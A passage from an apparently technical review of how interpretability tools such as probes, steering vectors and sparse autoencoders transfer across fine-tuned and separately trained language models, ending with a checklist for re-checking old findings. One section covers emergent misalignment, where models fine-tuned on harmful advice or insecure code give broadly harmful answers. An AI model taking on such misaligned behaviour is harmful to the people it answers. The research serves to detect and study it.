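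The transfer scores are ratios, so a small change in accuracy can shift them a lot. If a model gains only two percentage points from its own vectors, a one-point change moves the score by 0.5. The extreme values of 0.94 and −0.34 could therefore reflect fairly small differences in accuracy.

Even when a steering vector transfers successfully, the two models may also not reason alike. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only for the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, produced about three-quarters of the vector's performance gain. A vector like this could work in any model that performs better when its answer starts with "To".

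### A shared direction for misalignment?

Most transfer tests compare a base model with one of its descendants. Research on emergent misalignment also compares different fine-tunes of the same checkpoint. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a similar figure of 0.90 for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with a chance baseline of 0.11. The published models in Nadaf's study were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, so their training data all took the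 form of advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from more varied training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while the medical direction and one from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Changing the format but not the content also changed the direction. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, training on medical advice rewritten as computer code gave a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the one from the original advice.

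Another experiment tested the directions causally in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction from its activations left 1.30% of its answers misaligned. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead left 15.28% misaligned, more than with no intervention. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so a shared origin was not enough for the direction to transfer, and similar training data seems to have mattered more.

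The fine-tuned models could still use representations they inherited from their shared base model. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original Qwen model by presenting the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and of a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the directions matter for misalignment, although removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

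*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for shared attention heads. It inserts each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the base model and measures how much the output contributes to the misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same locations in every fine-tune. Heads in the same location could still have different functions, so the study tests location and function separately.

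### Transfer without a shared checkpoint

If a common checkpoint were essential, tools would fail between models that developers had pretrained separately. Used directly, they generally do, because the two models have no common coordinates. But researchers can run both models on ordinary text and fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's:

h(B) ≈ M·h(A) + b.

Suppose model B's activations are approximately a linear map of model A's plus a constant, h(B) ≈ M·h(A) + b. A steering vector v is a difference between two activations in model A, so b cancels and the vector for model B is M·v. Transferring a probe with weights w requires the reverse map, h(A) ≈ N·h(B) + c. The probe's score in model A is w·h(A), which is approximately (N'w)·h(B) plus a constant, so the probe for model B is N'w, where N' is the transpose of N. For example, if model B stores the same feature at ten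 times the scale, the steering vector must be ten times as large and the probe's weight a tenth as large.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested this with chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they planned to test. They then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between each pair of models in both directions, which gave 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model.

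The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. Sadeghi and Becker describe this difference as a tendency because nine combinations were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

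Probes have an advantage in this comparison because a probe with an AUC close to 1 can lose a lot of separation between the classes while its AUC hardly falls. The probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and by that measure they beat steering in only nine combinations. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

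Transfer depended on using the right map. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the map meant for steering vectors, the transfer scores fell to between −0.10 and 0.17.

The gap between probes and steering arises partly because the direction that best detects a concept usually isn't the one that best changes it, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A successful probe transfer therefore doesn't establish that steering will transfer as well.

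Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used similar maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. The models had learned from the same data but did not start from a common checkpoint. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, when applied to mapped activations from the 160-million-parameter model, was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transferred steering vectors meant to change the language of Gemma's answers worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

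SAEs transferred less well, performing better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the target model. Starting from a transferred SAE still cut the computation needed to train one for the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50% at high levels of accuracy.

Models of different sizes or designs have different numbers of weights, so no straight line connects them in weight space and a loss barrier between them can't be defined. Linear mode connectivity therefore can't be a requirement for transferring probes, steering vectors or features. Transfer requires both models to represent the relevant information in ways that a simple map can match up.

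### What a common origin adds

Fine-tunes of one checkpoint don't need a fitted map because they start with the same coordinates, and this seems to help probes. Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the reasoning models without any map, compared with the 65% to 79% that Sadeghi and Becker found between unrelated models. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different concepts with different kinds of probe, and because errors in the maps lower Sadeghi and Becker's figures.

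A common origin also makes it easy to match components between models. After fine-tuning, head 5 in layer 12 has an obvious counterpart in the parent model, so researchers can check whether the two heads do the same job. A linear map between two unrelated models' residual streams doesn't pair up their heads or neurons, so for studying circuits, this matching is a bigger advantage than not needing the map.

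But a common origin doesn't guarantee that the models use a direction in the same way. Sinii and colleagues' swaps between close relatives had a median transfer score of 0.34, so vectors can transfer poorly even between close relatives. Steering between unrelated models reached 0.44 to 0.93, but this doesn't show that unrelated models transfer better, because the two results come from different kinds of vector and different tasks.

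These advantages come from the shared checkpoint and the short distance to it, not from the low-loss line between the fine-tunes.

### Checking an old finding after an update

The coarse location of a mechanism seems to survive fine-tuning most often. In several case studies, including those on following the prompt over memory, the most important attention heads for a behaviour were largely the same before and after fine-tuning. Probe directions are the next most likely to transfer, followed by steering vectors, which vary much more. Sparse circuits are the least dependable, and their transfer scores in the anchoring study were erratic. SAE dictionaries usually still reconstruct activations well, but their feature descriptions need checking.

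This order is tentative because the studies use different models and measures. It also partly reflects how specific each finding is. If the connections of certain heads change, a circuit diagram of those connections is no longer accurate, but the heads may still matter.

Before relying on an old finding, a researcher could run these checks:

1. **Compare the models' behaviour.** Run the old and new models on the same inputs, including counterfactual ones. Even if their answers differ, the old tool may still work.
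2. **Test the old tool beside a new one.** Apply it unchanged to the new model, then build the same tool from scratch with the same examples. For a probe, this is cheap, and Tsatsos used only 450 prompts. The angle between the old and new directions is no substitute, since it did not predict transfer in those tests.
3. **Include a simple baseline.** Compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text, and a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. Without this step, a keyword detector can pass for a stable internal representation.
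4. **Reset the threshold.** Use fresh examples from the new model, and count false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. If developers trained the new model against the probe, fit a new probe as well.
5. **Reread the features.** For an SAE, measure reconstruction on the kind of text the new model will handle, then look again at which inputs activate the features that matter.
6. **Repeat the intervention.** For a steering vector or circuit, measure the effect on the new model's output and on unrelated tasks. If an old circuit fails, repeat the extraction on different examples before concluding that the mechanism has changed.

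A team with little time should run the second and fourth checks first for a probe, and the sixth first for anything it plans to use to change or explain behaviour.
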